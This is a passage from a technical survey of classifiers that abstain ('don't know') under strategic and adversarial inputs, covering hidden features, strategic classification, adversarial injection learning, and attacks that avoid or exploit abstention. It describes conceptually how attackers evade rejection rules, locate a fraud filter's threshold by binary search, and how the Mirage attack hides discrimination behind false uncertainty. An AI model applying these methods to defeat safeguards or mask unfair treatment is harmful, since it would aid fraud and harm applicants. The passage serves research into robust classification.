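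This argument is known as unravelling. Suppose sellers with 100, 60 and 20 apples all say nothing, and buyers pay for the average of 60. The seller with 100 does better by revealing the number. Buyers then expect an average of 40 from the silent sellers, so the seller with 60 reveals that number too. Only the seller with 20 is still silent, so buyers can infer that number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of information about a product. If the buyer can detect any withholding and responds sensibly to every report, the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces. The salesman may then show the k most favourable pieces, while the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. This is an equilibrium because neither side gains by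 changing its behaviour.

A truthful classifier builds the same scepticism into a published rule. Buyers in the economic models work out what silence means, whereas a college announces how it will treat a missing mark and applicants respond. The college can therefore accept or reject everyone with a missing mark, whichever leads to fewer mistakes.

### Applicants who have nothing to reveal

Unravelling requires honest sellers, and Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, lists two further conditions. The seller must always have the information, and buyers must know this. Disclosure must also cost nothing. If some sellers might not have the information, buyers allow that a silent seller may be one of them. Jiang (2025) explains in a later lecture from the same course that people with sufficiently bad news can then withhold it, although buyers remain sceptical.

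For example, suppose 30 percent of applicants never took an exam, and the rest have marks spread evenly between 0 and 100. Those who didn't take it would also have averaged 50. If the college assumes that every applicant who reports no mark has the average ability of that group, its estimate settles at about 35. Everyone with a mark below 35 hides it, and they make up about 45 percent of the group. They benefit because the college can't distinguish them from applicants who never took the exam, whose ability it underestimates by about 15 marks on average.

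Assuming the worst about missing information removes the benefit of hiding it but leaves the innocent group even worse off. In Krishnaswamy and colleagues' example, the best truthful rule rejects applicants who took only the ACT and did well, because otherwise people with a high ACT score and a low SAT score could hide their SAT score. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may disadvantage people with more missing data, such as immigrants without a credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if the classifier accepted an application with no features, anyone could get in by submitting one.

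Some people also have good reasons to keep information private. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model shouldn't draw conclusions from someone's decision not to share optional data. Its example is a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app. People who use such apps tend to exercise more, so an ordinary model may charge non-users more even if they are just as fit.

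The researchers trained ordinary models on eight datasets and compared them with models that never used the optional feature, looking at predictions for cases where that feature was missing. In data on criminal reoffending, the share of these people who received the favourable prediction fell from 51.2 to 32.9 percent. The size of this drop partly reflects the experiment's design, because the researchers removed values with a probability that depended on the value. In the two datasets where values were naturally missing, one on a water treatment plant and one on sick horses, the drops were only 2.6 and 5.2 percentage points.

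Their alternative is to give people who don't share a feature the best estimate for everyone with the same compulsory information, including those who did share it. Suppose three customers have the same compulsory details. Two share their fitness scores and cost the insurer $3,000 and $5,000, while the third doesn't and costs $64,000. The estimate for a new customer who doesn't share a score is $24,000, the average of all three, instead of the $64,000 that the one non-sharer cost. To train a model this way, the designer copies each record that contains the optional entry, removes the entry from the copy, and adds the copy to the training data.

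In the college example, this approach accepts everyone with a missing mark, because 64 of the 100 applicants are qualified. Low scorers then hide their marks, and the college makes 36 mistakes, four more than under the best truthful rule. But it no longer rejects the 20 qualified people who never took the exam. Leemann and colleagues prove that their model has the lowest possible loss for a decision-maker who has to treat missing data this way, even when people share only what helps them. They also suggest automatically ignoring an optional feature if it would hurt the applicant. Sharing then can't hurt them, so this version is truthful too.

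### What a forced classifier can and cannot prevent

A truthful classifier never has to abstain, yet applicants can't get a better answer by hiding features. Like the tumour classifier that answers "malignant" on a shared view, it relies on the adversary wanting only one kind of mistake. When applicants want to be accepted, its error rate is the same as if they all revealed every feature.

Suppose instead that someone else can remove the optional mark from any application and wants the college to make as many mistakes as possible. If the college accepts only applicants with high marks, this person can make it reject all 36 qualified high scorers by removing their marks. These 36 mistakes and the 32 the college already makes give a robust error of 68 percent.

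A predictor that abstains whenever the optional mark is missing, as the rule of considering all completions would require, has a robust error of only 12 percent. It misclassifies the 4 unqualified high scorers and the 8 qualified low scorers when their marks are visible. However, it abstains on the 30 people who never took the exam. If abstention leads to an interview, low scorers may prefer that to rejection and hide their marks, which would leave the college with 60 people to interview.

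### Abstaining when applicants can change how they look

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies abstention for applicants who alter what the classifier observes but hide nothing. For example, a job seeker who exaggerates on a CV looks more qualified without becoming more qualified. The paper belongs to strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects adjust their data to get a better result.

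The model is a Stackelberg game, in which the decision-maker first commits to a classifier and a rule for abstaining, and announces both. Each applicant then chooses what to show in response. Applicants gain 1 from acceptance and nothing from rejection or abstention, and they lose more the larger the change they make. They make the smallest change that gets them accepted, provided that they lose no more than 1 by making it. The decision-maker loses 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention, as in Chow's model.

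Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the best abstention rule never leaves the decision-maker worse off than having no option to abstain. One available rule is never to abstain, and applicants respond to it exactly as they would without the option, so the best rule must do at least as well. The result holds for any fixed classifier, any data and any value of c, but it does not cover badly chosen abstention rules.

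### A case study with one feature

In the paper's case study, applicants' true scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and an applicant is qualified if their true score is above zero. The classifier accepts anyone whose observed score is at least zero. Let K be the largest change an applicant is willing to make. Without abstention, everyone with a true score between −K and 0 raises their observed score to 0 and is accepted. If K is 1, the classifier misclassifies a quarter of all applicants.

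The decision-maker can now abstain on observed scores between −T and T, so an applicant has to reach T to be accepted. If c is below 0.5 and K is at most 2, the best choice is T = K. With K = 1, qualified applicants with scores between 0 and 1 move up to 1 and are accepted. For unqualified applicants, 1 is too far away, so they leave their scores alone. The classifier makes no mistakes and abstains on the quarter of applicants with scores between −1 and 0. With c = 0.3, the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

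The threshold has to suit the losses. If c were 0.9 and the decision-maker set T to 2, it would abstain on three quarters of applicants and its average loss would be 0.675, much higher than if it never abstained.

Abstention doesn't always reduce manipulation. The table shows how far unqualified applicants move their scores, averaged over all applicants, when the decision-maker chooses the best threshold.

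| K | No abstention | Abstention, c below 0.5 | Abstention, c above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.844 |

When scores are hard to change (K up to 2), abstention reduces manipulation by unqualified applicants. When they are easier to change, as with K = 3, abstention leads fewer of them to manipulate their scores, but those who do have to move them further, so the average amount of manipulation rises. If K is above 4, anyone can reach any threshold, and the loss is 0.5 whether or not the decision-maker can abstain.

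The table also leaves out qualified applicants. With K = 1 and a low penalty for abstaining, half of them have to exaggerate their scores to be accepted, although none had to before. Total manipulation is still 0.125, but all of it now comes from qualified applicants.

The gains in this case study also depend on keeping the classifier fixed. If the decision-maker could raise the acceptance threshold from 0 to K, a forced classifier would make no mistakes when K is at most 2, because qualified applicants would move up to K and unqualified ones could not. As with hidden marks, a forced classifier can be enough when everyone wants the same answer. But raising the threshold works only if every applicant has the same K and the decision-maker knows it. If some qualified applicants were less willing or able to exaggerate, the higher threshold would wrongly reject them.

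### Repeated tests and honest effort

Applicants in that model can't become better qualified. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) let applicants either improve or cheat as they move through increasingly difficult tests. Applicants move up a level if they pass, move down if they fail, and stay where they are if the classifier abstains. Higher levels bring greater rewards. Cheating takes less effort than improving by the same amount, but its effect lasts for only one test, while skill carries over and fades gradually.

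If the steps between levels are small enough, someone who only improves can do better in the long run than someone who only cheats. The improver tends to stay near the top level, while the cheat's real skill falls to zero and they stay around the highest level they can reach by cheating alone. This result fails if cheating costs much less than improving or the rewards are very large. In the main simulations the costs were close, at 0.75 per unit for cheating and 0.80 for improving.

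The theory compares people who think only about the next test, and Huang and colleagues leave open how someone planning further ahead would behave in general. Changing how readily the classifiers abstained had only mild effects in their simulations. The advantage of honest effort therefore seems to come mainly from the small steps and lasting skill, and less from abstention.

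## Learners that abstain when test inputs may be anything

Each defence so far depends on knowing something about the adversary, such as how many features they can hide, which directions they can move in or which answer they want. Another line of research drops these limits and lets the adversary present any input. It assumes instead that a single rule from a known family gives the correct class of every input, including those the adversary picks. Whether this assumption holds when features are hidden depends on what is left visible.

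### Answering only where the surviving rules agree

The simplest such learner uses disagreement-based abstention. It keeps every rule in the family that fits the labelled examples so far, answers when all these rules give a new input the same class, and abstains otherwise. The correct rule fits every example, so it is always among those kept, and any answer the learner gives is therefore correct. The conservative updating rule is similar, but it checks every value that could be hidden instead of every rule that could be correct.

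Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and an input is positive if it is at least as large as some unknown threshold. If the learner has seen negative examples at 0.2 and 0.35 and positive examples at 0.6 and 0.9, the threshold must be above 0.35 and at most 0.6. The learner answers "negative" for inputs up to 0.35 and "positive" for inputs from 0.6, and abstains in between.

A classifier that cannot abstain must guess in the gap. The adversary can present a point inside it, and whichever class the classifier predicts, some threshold in the gap makes that prediction wrong. The gap shrinks each time but never closes, so the adversary can repeat this forever. Random guessing only halves the number of mistakes.

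Ordinary inputs rarely fall in the gap between the largest negative and the smallest positive seen so far, where the learner abstains. If n + 1 ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one can fall in the gap only if it is the largest negative or the smallest positive of them all, which has a probability of at most 2/(n + 1). Over 1,000 ordinary inputs, that adds up to at most about 14 abstentions on average. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) work through this example in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* and point out that the bound still holds when an adversary adds inputs, because those inputs are correctly labelled and can only narrow the gap.

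The method fails for a slightly richer family, in which an input is positive if it lies between two unknown numbers. While all the examples are negative, a very short interval could still surround any new point, so the learner abstains on everything it has not seen. The star number shows which families have this problem. It is the largest number of inputs for which some rule in the family can be replaced by another that gives a different answer on any chosen one of them and the same answers on the rest. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. If the star number s is finite, the learner abstains on at most about s log T of T ordinary inputs. If it is infinite, abstentions can grow in proportion to T.

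### Using the test inputs to decide where to abstain

A learner can answer more often if it accepts a few mistakes, but then an adversary who finds one mistake can submit the same input thousands of times. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by giving the learner the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides where to abstain.

When all the training examples in the interval problem are negative, the true interval must fit between two neighbouring examples. The learner can answer "negative" in each gap that contains at most k test inputs and abstain in gaps that contain more. It then makes at most k mistakes, wherever the interval is. A cluster of test inputs where there are no training examples is suspicious as a group, even if each input looks normal.

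Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the n training examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still to be answered.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever it disagrees with h, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and use h to answer the remaining inputs.

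The adversary may study h, the training data and the algorithm before choosing the test batch, but still can't cause errors on more than a share ε of it. The correct rule is among those compared in step 2, so if h were wrong on more than that share, the correct rule would disagree with it there and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, so it seldom abstains on ordinary test inputs, which come from the same source.

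The guarantee depends on the family's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way using two classes. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. With n training and n test inputs, the error and the natural abstention rate are each at most about √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. For intervals, with 99 percent confidence, both rates are at most 7.6 percent with 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs, and at most 0.9 percent with a million of each. Without an adversary, an ordinary learner's error falls much faster, roughly as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) in their model.

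The algorithm limits the share of a batch that an adversary can cause to be misclassified, whereas robust error considers each input separately. An adversary who alters a single test input may well succeed, because the rule that would expose the mistake disagrees with h on only that input, a share of the batch far below ε. In a batch of 10,000 with a limit of 7.6 percent, the guarantee allows about 760 wrong answers.

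Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on images of eight handwritten letters. Their adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel very slightly each time. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain when uncertain, had an error rate of 0.02 percent on ordinary letters and 76.8 percent on the adversarial test. It processes each image separately, so repetition doesn't make it more likely to abstain. A very simple variant of Rejectron trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and abstained on those the second classifier identified as test images. With a suitable threshold, it kept both errors and abstentions on ordinary letters low.

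### Charging for every abstention

Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, recovered the faster rate by returning to Chow's model, in which every abstention has a penalty c, even on an altered input. For each way of abstaining on the test batch, their learner calculates the highest loss that could result if any one of the rules that fit the training data were correct. It then chooses the way of abstaining that makes this worst-case loss lowest.

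This calculation uses only what the learner knows, yet the result is as good as if someone had pointed out the altered inputs. One option is to abstain on exactly those inputs, which has a worst-case loss of c times the share of altered inputs, plus the small loss any learner would risk on the ordinary ones. The learner chooses an option whose worst case is no higher, and its true loss can't exceed that worst case.

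For intervals with 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs, the loss on ordinary inputs is at most 0.64 percent with 99 percent confidence. If the adversary alters a tenth of the batch and c is 0.2, the total loss is at most 2.6 percent. The √(d/n) limit does not apply here because it is for learners that must limit both abstentions on the original inputs and errors on the altered ones, whereas Kalai and Kanade count only the loss on the batch that arrives.

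*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that an algorithm for deciding whether to trust a test set as a whole can be converted into one that decides input by input, even though deciding input by input may seem harder.

### Adversarial inputs in a stream

A content filter or a medical system often has to respond to each input as it arrives rather than wait for a batch. Goel and colleagues study a sequence of T inputs in which an adversary decides, before each round, whether to inject an input of its choice or let a genuine one through. The learner answers or abstains and then receives the correct label, but never finds out which inputs were injected. Heinzler's thesis builds on this model and penalises abstention only on genuine inputs.

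Two errors count against the learner:

- mistakes, meaning wrong answers on any input, ordinary or injected
- needless abstentions, meaning abstentions on ordinary inputs

The adversary may inject any number of inputs, and the learner can abstain on them for free.

Because the learner sees the correct label after each round, a mistake can give it enough information to be worth making. When learning an interval, for example, it can predict "negative" for a point between two negative examples, where a disagreement-based learner would abstain. If the prediction is wrong, the point lies inside the interval. The learner can make this mistake only once, and from then on it only has to locate the two ends, each of which it can learn like a threshold.

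Goel and colleagues extend this to every family with finite VC dimension, provided that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. The learner measures its uncertainty as the probability that the surviving rules could label k new inputs drawn from that distribution in every possible way. For each new input it receives, it calculates what this probability would become under each of the two possible labels. If both values would be at least 60 percent of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty.

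A wrong prediction therefore cuts the uncertainty by at least 40 percent, which limits mistakes. Ordinary inputs for which both labels would leave a lot of uncertainty are rare, which limits needless abstentions. k starts at d and falls by one whenever the probability becomes very small. The expected number of mistakes is at most d² log T, and the expected number of needless abstentions is at most 6d. For a million rounds with d = 2, these bounds are about 55 mistakes and 12 needless abstentions, however many inputs the adversary injects. The result also holds if the learner receives no label after abstaining.

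### The cost of not knowing what is ordinary

A learner that doesn't know the distribution can't simply estimate it from past inputs, because some of them may be injected. Goel and colleagues found algorithms for families with VC dimension 1 and for boxes, where an input is positive if each of its p features lies within a certain range. The learner for boxes keeps the smallest box around the positive examples so far. When an uncertain input falls outside this box, the learner counts the earlier inputs that lie between the box and the new input on at least one feature. It answers "negative" if there are at least m of them and abstains otherwise.

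If a "negative" answer is wrong, the box grows past all m of those earlier inputs on some feature. It can grow past each input only p times, so there are at most about pT/m mistakes. Needless abstentions are also rare, because few ordinary inputs are among the m closest to the true box on any side. Setting m near √T makes both errors grow roughly as √T. Heinzler, who corrected several of the original proofs, obtained bounds for both errors on the order of p√(T log T).

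For a million inputs, √T is 1,000, far more than the 55 mistakes and 12 abstentions achievable with a known distribution. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that such a gap is unavoidable even for some families with VC dimension 1. In their example, each rule is a path from the root to a leaf of a tree with many branches, and an input is positive if it lies on the path.

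With a million rounds, the adversary divides the sequence into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Each input in a block is picked at random from about 1,000 branches at the same fork, only one of which is on the path. Each block uses a fork further along the path, so finding the right branch in one block doesn't help in the next. One randomly chosen block contains ordinary inputs and the adversary injects the rest, but the two kinds look the same.

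If the learner abstains, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the input was ordinary. If it answers, its best answer is "negative", which is wrong about 1 time in 1,000 until the right branch appears. Either choice has an expected error of about 0.001 per round, so the total is on the order of 1,000. A learner that knew the distribution would recognise the ordinary block and could abstain everywhere else without penalty.

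Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, proved a more general trade-off. For a certain family with VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force every learner to make, in expectation over T rounds, either at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions. In a million rounds, a learner that averages less than about one mistake must therefore average at least 15,800 needless abstentions. The algorithm that Goel and colleagues designed for VC dimension 1 can keep mistakes to about T^α and needless abstentions to about T^(1−α), so the trade-off is tight for these families up to constant and logarithmic factors.

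Yu and Blanchard achieve about T^(3α) mistakes and T^(1−α) needless abstentions, for α up to one third, on any family with finite VC dimension. Their method combines many weak learners, each based on a different guess about which past inputs were ordinary. It requires the adversary to fix the injected inputs in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner, they prove similar bounds only for families with additional structure, such as linear classifiers, and leave the general case open.

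### Noisy and arbitrary labels

These results assume that every label is correct, so a single example can permanently eliminate a candidate rule. Heinzler studied thresholds when labels are flipped at random with a fixed probability. Injected inputs are then labelled by the same noisy process as ordinary ones, and the learner needs several labels before it can discard part of the range. Heinzler measured the learner's mistakes against those of the best threshold, which is also sometimes wrong.

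*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) lets the adversary choose every label freely. The method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules where the second is positive whenever the first is. A bracket answers where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. For example, thresholds at 0.5 and 0.6 form a bracket that abstains from 0.5 up to 0.6. If a third rule lies between the two, such as a threshold at 0.57, the bracket either gives the same answer as that rule or abstains, so it never makes more mistakes than that rule.

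The learner abstains throughout a first block of inputs. At the start of each later block, it builds a collection of brackets that together cover every rule in the family and would not have abstained on any past input. It then picks a bracket at random for each answer, and lowers a bracket's chance of selection whenever that bracket is wrong. The learner doesn't need to work out which past inputs were injected, because requiring the brackets to answer on those inputs too only makes the brackets tighter.

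The table compares the main results. The first row gives an upper bound. The other rows omit constants, logarithms and the complexity of the family, and their last column gives the size of both errors when α is chosen to balance them.

| Setting | Mistakes | Needless abstentions | One million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known distribution, VC dimension d (Goel and colleagues) | d² log T | 6d | 55 and 12 if d = 2 |
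| Unknown distribution, VC dimension 1 (Goel and colleagues) | T^α | T^(1−α) | 1,000 |
| Unknown distribution, any finite VC dimension, injections fixed in advance (Yu and Blanchard) | T^(3α) | T^(1−α) | 31,600 |
| Unknown distribution, linear classifiers (Montasser) | T^α | T^(1−α) | 1,000 |
| As above, with arbitrary labels (Montasser) | √(T^(1+α)) more than the best rule | T^(1−α) | 10,000 |

For linear classifiers with two features, Edelman and Goel had earlier bounded both errors by T^(2/3) when labels are correct. Montasser improves this to about √T for any number of features, against adversaries who react to the learner. The method also covers neural networks built from threshold units, but not every family of classifiers, because some with a VC dimension of only 2 need far too many brackets.

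### Whether the guarantees cover hidden features

We can apply this theory to hidden features by treating each partial view as a separate input. If the visible features always determine the class, one rule can label every view correctly. As long as the family contains that rule, the guarantees for correct labels hold however many features the adversary hides. But if two classes share a view, as with the half-covered 3 and 8, no rule can label both correctly. The guarantees then don't apply, because their proofs require a rule that fits every example. This is an inference from the theorems' assumptions.

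In Zaffalon and Miranda's example, feature B starts to go missing for a different reason after training. All the surviving rules put records with A = 1 and B missing in class 1, so the disagreement-based learner keeps predicting class 1 after their true class has changed to 0. Rejectron would make the same mistake however often such records appeared in the test batch, because it never abstains on an input from its training data. The conservative updating rule would abstain, since it considers both possible values of B.

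Whether the assumption holds also depends on what the label describes. Goldwasser and colleagues mention spammers who cover part of an explicit image with a large coloured rectangle to get past a filter. If the filter has to judge the image as posted, the covered image has its own correct class and the assumption can hold. But a doctor wants to know whether the patient is ill, and a record with a missing test may not contain enough information to determine that.

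Results that tolerate imperfect rules apply to shared views, but their guarantees are weak. Suppose a fifth of the test inputs are shared views, half from each of two classes. Every rule that always answers is wrong on at least 10 percent of the test inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an upper bound on the learner's error that includes the test error of a reference rule from the family, so here the bound can't be below 10 percent. A learner that recognised the shared views could do much better by abstaining on them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement.

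The same problem affects Montasser's result, which compares the learner with the best rule in the family. If an adversary injects 100,000 shared views, half from each class, into a million inputs, that rule makes at least 50,000 mistakes. The guarantee still holds if the learner makes about 10,000 more mistakes than that rule, ignoring constants and logarithms, even though the learner could have abstained on every injected view without penalty. A stricter version counts the best rule's mistakes only on inputs that the learner answers, but a learner that answers on every shared view and is wrong half the time would still satisfy it.

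Heinzler's noisy model excludes some hiding attacks. The adversary may not inject inputs from regions where ordinary inputs have zero probability, so it may not hide a combination of features that are never missing together in ordinary data.

Goel and colleagues suggest extending their work to partial concept classes, in which a rule may leave some inputs unlabelled. This would describe a shared view more naturally, since the correct rule could leave that view unlabelled.

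## What abstaining costs and how it can be abused

A designer who wants fewer wrong answers under attack can always make the predictor abstain more often. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti proved that this involves a tradeoff, whichever inputs the predictor abstains on. Attackers can also exploit the option to abstain, and operators can use it as an excuse not to answer.

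### The price of a larger abstention region

The proof compares the nominal error, which counts mistakes and abstentions on unattacked inputs, with the adversarial error, which counts only mistakes on attacked inputs.

Suppose the designer enlarges the region where the predictor abstains without moving the boundaries between classes. The predictor now abstains on unattacked inputs in the added region that it used to classify correctly, which raises the nominal error. Unattacked inputs there that it used to misclassify still count as errors. It also abstains on attacked inputs there that it used to misclassify, which lowers the adversarial error. If 5 percent of all unattacked inputs lie in the added region and were classified correctly, and 12 percent of all attacked inputs lie there and were misclassified, the nominal error rises by 5 percentage points and the adversarial error falls by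 12.

The rate at which abstaining trades nominal error for adversarial error depends on where the classifier abstains, so the choice of region matters. With a single feature, the best region has the same rate at each of its edges. Otherwise the designer could lower the adversarial error at the same nominal error by extending the region at the edge with the better rate and shrinking it at another.

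The researchers tested the trade-off on MNIST with four classifiers that differed in how fast their scores could change as the image changed. Each abstained when its top probability fell below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1, the nominal error climbed to 100 percent and the adversarial error fell to zero for all four. For the classifier whose scores could change fastest, the abstention region covered only a tenth of the input space at a threshold of 0.95, then quickly grew to cover all of it as the threshold rose further. This leaves little room to adjust the threshold finely.

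The theorem keeps the boundaries fixed, so it doesn't rule out lowering both errors by moving the boundaries. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) compared two methods on CIFAR-10, with an adversary who could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. In the simpler one, a classifier already trained against attacks abstains on any image within a certain distance of a boundary, so an adversary has to push an image that far past the boundary. In the other, a single network learns the classes and a "don't know" output together.

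| Method | Natural abstention rate (%) | Nominal error (%) | Adversarial error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Abstains within 4 of a boundary | 30.1 | 37.1 | 29.2 |
| Abstains within 8 of a boundary | 47.7 | 50.3 | 11.7 |
| Learns classes and abstention together | 34.3 | 35.6 | 28.2 |

The network in the last row has slightly lower errors of both kinds than the simple predictor in the second row, even though the researchers attacked the network with six methods and the predictor with one. On MNIST, joint training more than halved the adversarial error at the same nominal error. On CIFAR-10, however, every setting that brought the adversarial error below 30 percent also made the predictor abstain on at least 30 percent of ordinary images.

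Neither error rate penalizes abstaining on an attacked input, however slight the attack. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this favours predictors that reject many barely altered images they could have classified correctly. They add a penalty for such rejections that stays the same or falls as the alteration gets larger. A similar scale would make sense for hidden features, with a penalty for abstaining when one pixel is missing and none when the whole image is blank.

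### Attackers who plan around the abstention

The theorem assumes that the attacked inputs stay the same when the abstention region grows. A real adversary would look for attacks that fall outside the larger region, and if any exist, enlarging the region raises the nominal error without making the classifier safer.

Ordinary attacks don't look for a way past. They try to change the class, and often stop just across the boundary, where many predictors abstain. A test that counts those abstentions as successful defences overstates safety, because a slightly different attack might have reached a confident wrong answer. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore built attacks that must cause an error and avoid abstention at the same time. One of them adjusts the image step by step to increase

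highest score of any wrong class − max(score of the true class, score of "don't know")

and succeeds once this is positive. Another works only against the true class for the first half of its steps and then switches to this formula, which helps when the direct route gets stuck.

Against one CIFAR-10 predictor, which abstained on 30 percent of ordinary images, the weakest of the six attacks caused errors on 13.5 percent of images and the strongest on 30.1 percent. Together the attacks caused errors on 35.8 percent, because each succeeded on some images where others failed. That figure is a lower bound on the robust error, since another attack might cause errors on other images.

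One of Laidlaw and Feizi's two training losses is the formula that Wäldchen and colleagues later used for Morgana. It is low when the true class and "don't know" together get most of the probability. Searching for training attacks by maximising the losses directly often failed, so Laidlaw and Feizi used other formulas to find them. They also found that a network trained against one attack tended to be weak against another. A soundness figure measured with a single Morgana could therefore be too high, since the classifier might be weak against a different one.

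*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four common rejection scores on three image datasets, with attacks that targeted each score directly. One score was the network's top probability, and another measured how far its internal features were from those typical of the class. Between 97 and 100 percent of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the rejection rule. On CIFAR-10, when one attacked image and one ordinary image were picked at random, the network was more confident about the attacked one about 97 percent of the time.

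Their own defence adds a second network that checks the first one's answer and is trained on attacks designed to fool both. It wrongly rejected about 5 percent of ordinary images. Attacks that limited the change to each colour value got past it 51 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent on CIFAR-10 without that training. Even with that training, an attack that instead limited the total size of the change got past the second network about 95 percent of the time on two of the three image collections.

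A theorem by Florian Tramèr, cited in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026), gives a reason to expect difficulty here, because it shows that rejecting attacked inputs is no easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a selective predictor answers correctly on every ordinary input and never gives a wrong answer when an adversary moves one by up to ε. A forced classifier can search within ε/2 of the input it receives for a point where the selective predictor answers, and give that answer. If the adversary moved the input by at most ε/2, the original is one such point, so the search succeeds. Any point it finds is within ε of the original, so the answer is right. The search may be far too slow to use, but it shows that a forced classifier can in principle withstand attacks half as large.

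This argument fails when the adversary hides features. Starting from a partial view, the search would find other completions, and hiding features can't turn one completion into another. The selective predictor's guarantee doesn't cover those completions, so it doesn't protect the forced classifier. Abstention can therefore achieve something against hidden features that no forced classifier can, as with the 3 and the 8 that share a right half.

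### What an abstention reveals

If a predictor abstains only near a boundary, anyone who gets an abstention learns that a boundary is close. Gaikwad's example is a bank's fraud filter that gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the score is below a secret threshold b. The filter is allowed to abstain on 30 percent of ordinary transactions. It could abstain at random, by tossing a weighted coin for each transaction, or abstain whenever the score is within some distance δ of b.

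A fraudster who already knows b wants a transaction accepted as close to b as possible. Abstaining near the boundary prevents this, since the filter never accepts anything within δ of b. Under the coin rule, 70 percent of such attempts succeed, and the fraudster can try again after an abstention.

Someone who doesn't know b can find it by binary search. They first submit a transaction with a score of 0.5. If the filter accepts it, b must be higher, so they try 0.75. If the filter rejects it, they try 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. If the filter abstains near the boundary, an abstention ends the search early, because b must be within δ of the last score. For a classifier whose boundary has d separate parts, finding the boundary to within an error of ε takes about d × log(1/ε) queries. Gaikwad's theorem for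 the coin rule gives about d/ε in the worst case. For an error of 1 percent, that is roughly 7 queries per part compared with 100, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. Abstaining near the boundary would then work better than the coin rule against someone gaming a known classifier, but worse against someone trying to copy it.

The second half of this conclusion is less certain than the first. The halving in the search relies on the filter's "accept" and "reject" answers, which the coin rule also gives, at worst after a few repeated attempts. Gaikwad acknowledges that when there is a single threshold, an adversary who chooses queries freely can search just as fast under either rule. The same seems to hold for the larger classifiers in the theorem, because the proof of the fast rate assumes that the class changes only once along each direction searched, while the proof of the slow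 rate assumes that queries rarely hit the most informative inputs. The coin rule therefore seems to help against an adversary who must learn from ordinary traffic, but not against one who can submit any transaction they like.

The width of the abstention zone also affects how much an abstention reveals about b. If risk scores are spread evenly, abstaining on 30 percent of them means δ is 0.15, so an abstention narrows b only to a range 0.3 wide. The fast rate in the theorem requires δ to be about as small as the adversary's target error. An adversary could instead search for the edge of the zone, which lies exactly δ from b, but this works only if the edge is sharp and the adversary knows δ. A wide zone with a blurred edge would reveal less but require more abstentions.

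Gaikwad's experiments used seven tasks: predicting income from census data, distinguishing two pairs of image classes, and four kinds of text classification. In each, an adversary tried to copy a simple linear classifier by sending it random queries. Some adversaries received only the classifier's answer, while others also received the nearest input that would have produced the opposite answer. Gaikwad reports that this extra information cut the number of queries needed for a copy that disagreed with the original on 2 percent of inputs by a factor of between 5 and 200. These factors are rough. For the income data, the reported factor is more than 25, but the error rates at different numbers of queries suggest about 6.

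These tests show that information about the boundary helps someone copy a classifier, but they don't measure how much of that information abstentions reveal. The classifier never abstained during the tests, and the nearest input with the opposite label reveals far more than a "don't know" does.

A separate simulation tested the defence against gaming on two of the tasks. An attacker who knew the boundary and had 50 attempts always succeeded when the classifier never abstained or abstained at random 30 percent of the time, and never succeeded when it abstained near the boundary. But the abstention zone around the boundary covered 90 percent of the available inputs. Random abstention would have looked much better at that rate, and under either rule a classifier that abstained so often would be of little use to ordinary customers.

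Users can also probe a classifier by hiding features. A patient at the clinic described earlier could hide one entry at a time and find that the predictor abstains when the test result is hidden but still answers when the fever entry is hidden. The patient would then know which entry decides the diagnosis without ever seeing the model.

### "Don't know" as a cover for discrimination

Operators can also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly rejecting them. The lender labels these applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a long review or asks for more documents until they give up, so a regulator who counts rejections sees nothing unusual.

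The researchers built an attack called Mirage that makes a model behave this way. It trains the model as usual on everyone outside the chosen group. For people inside the group, it trains the model towards these probabilities, where C is the number of classes:

- true class: ε + (1 − ε)/C
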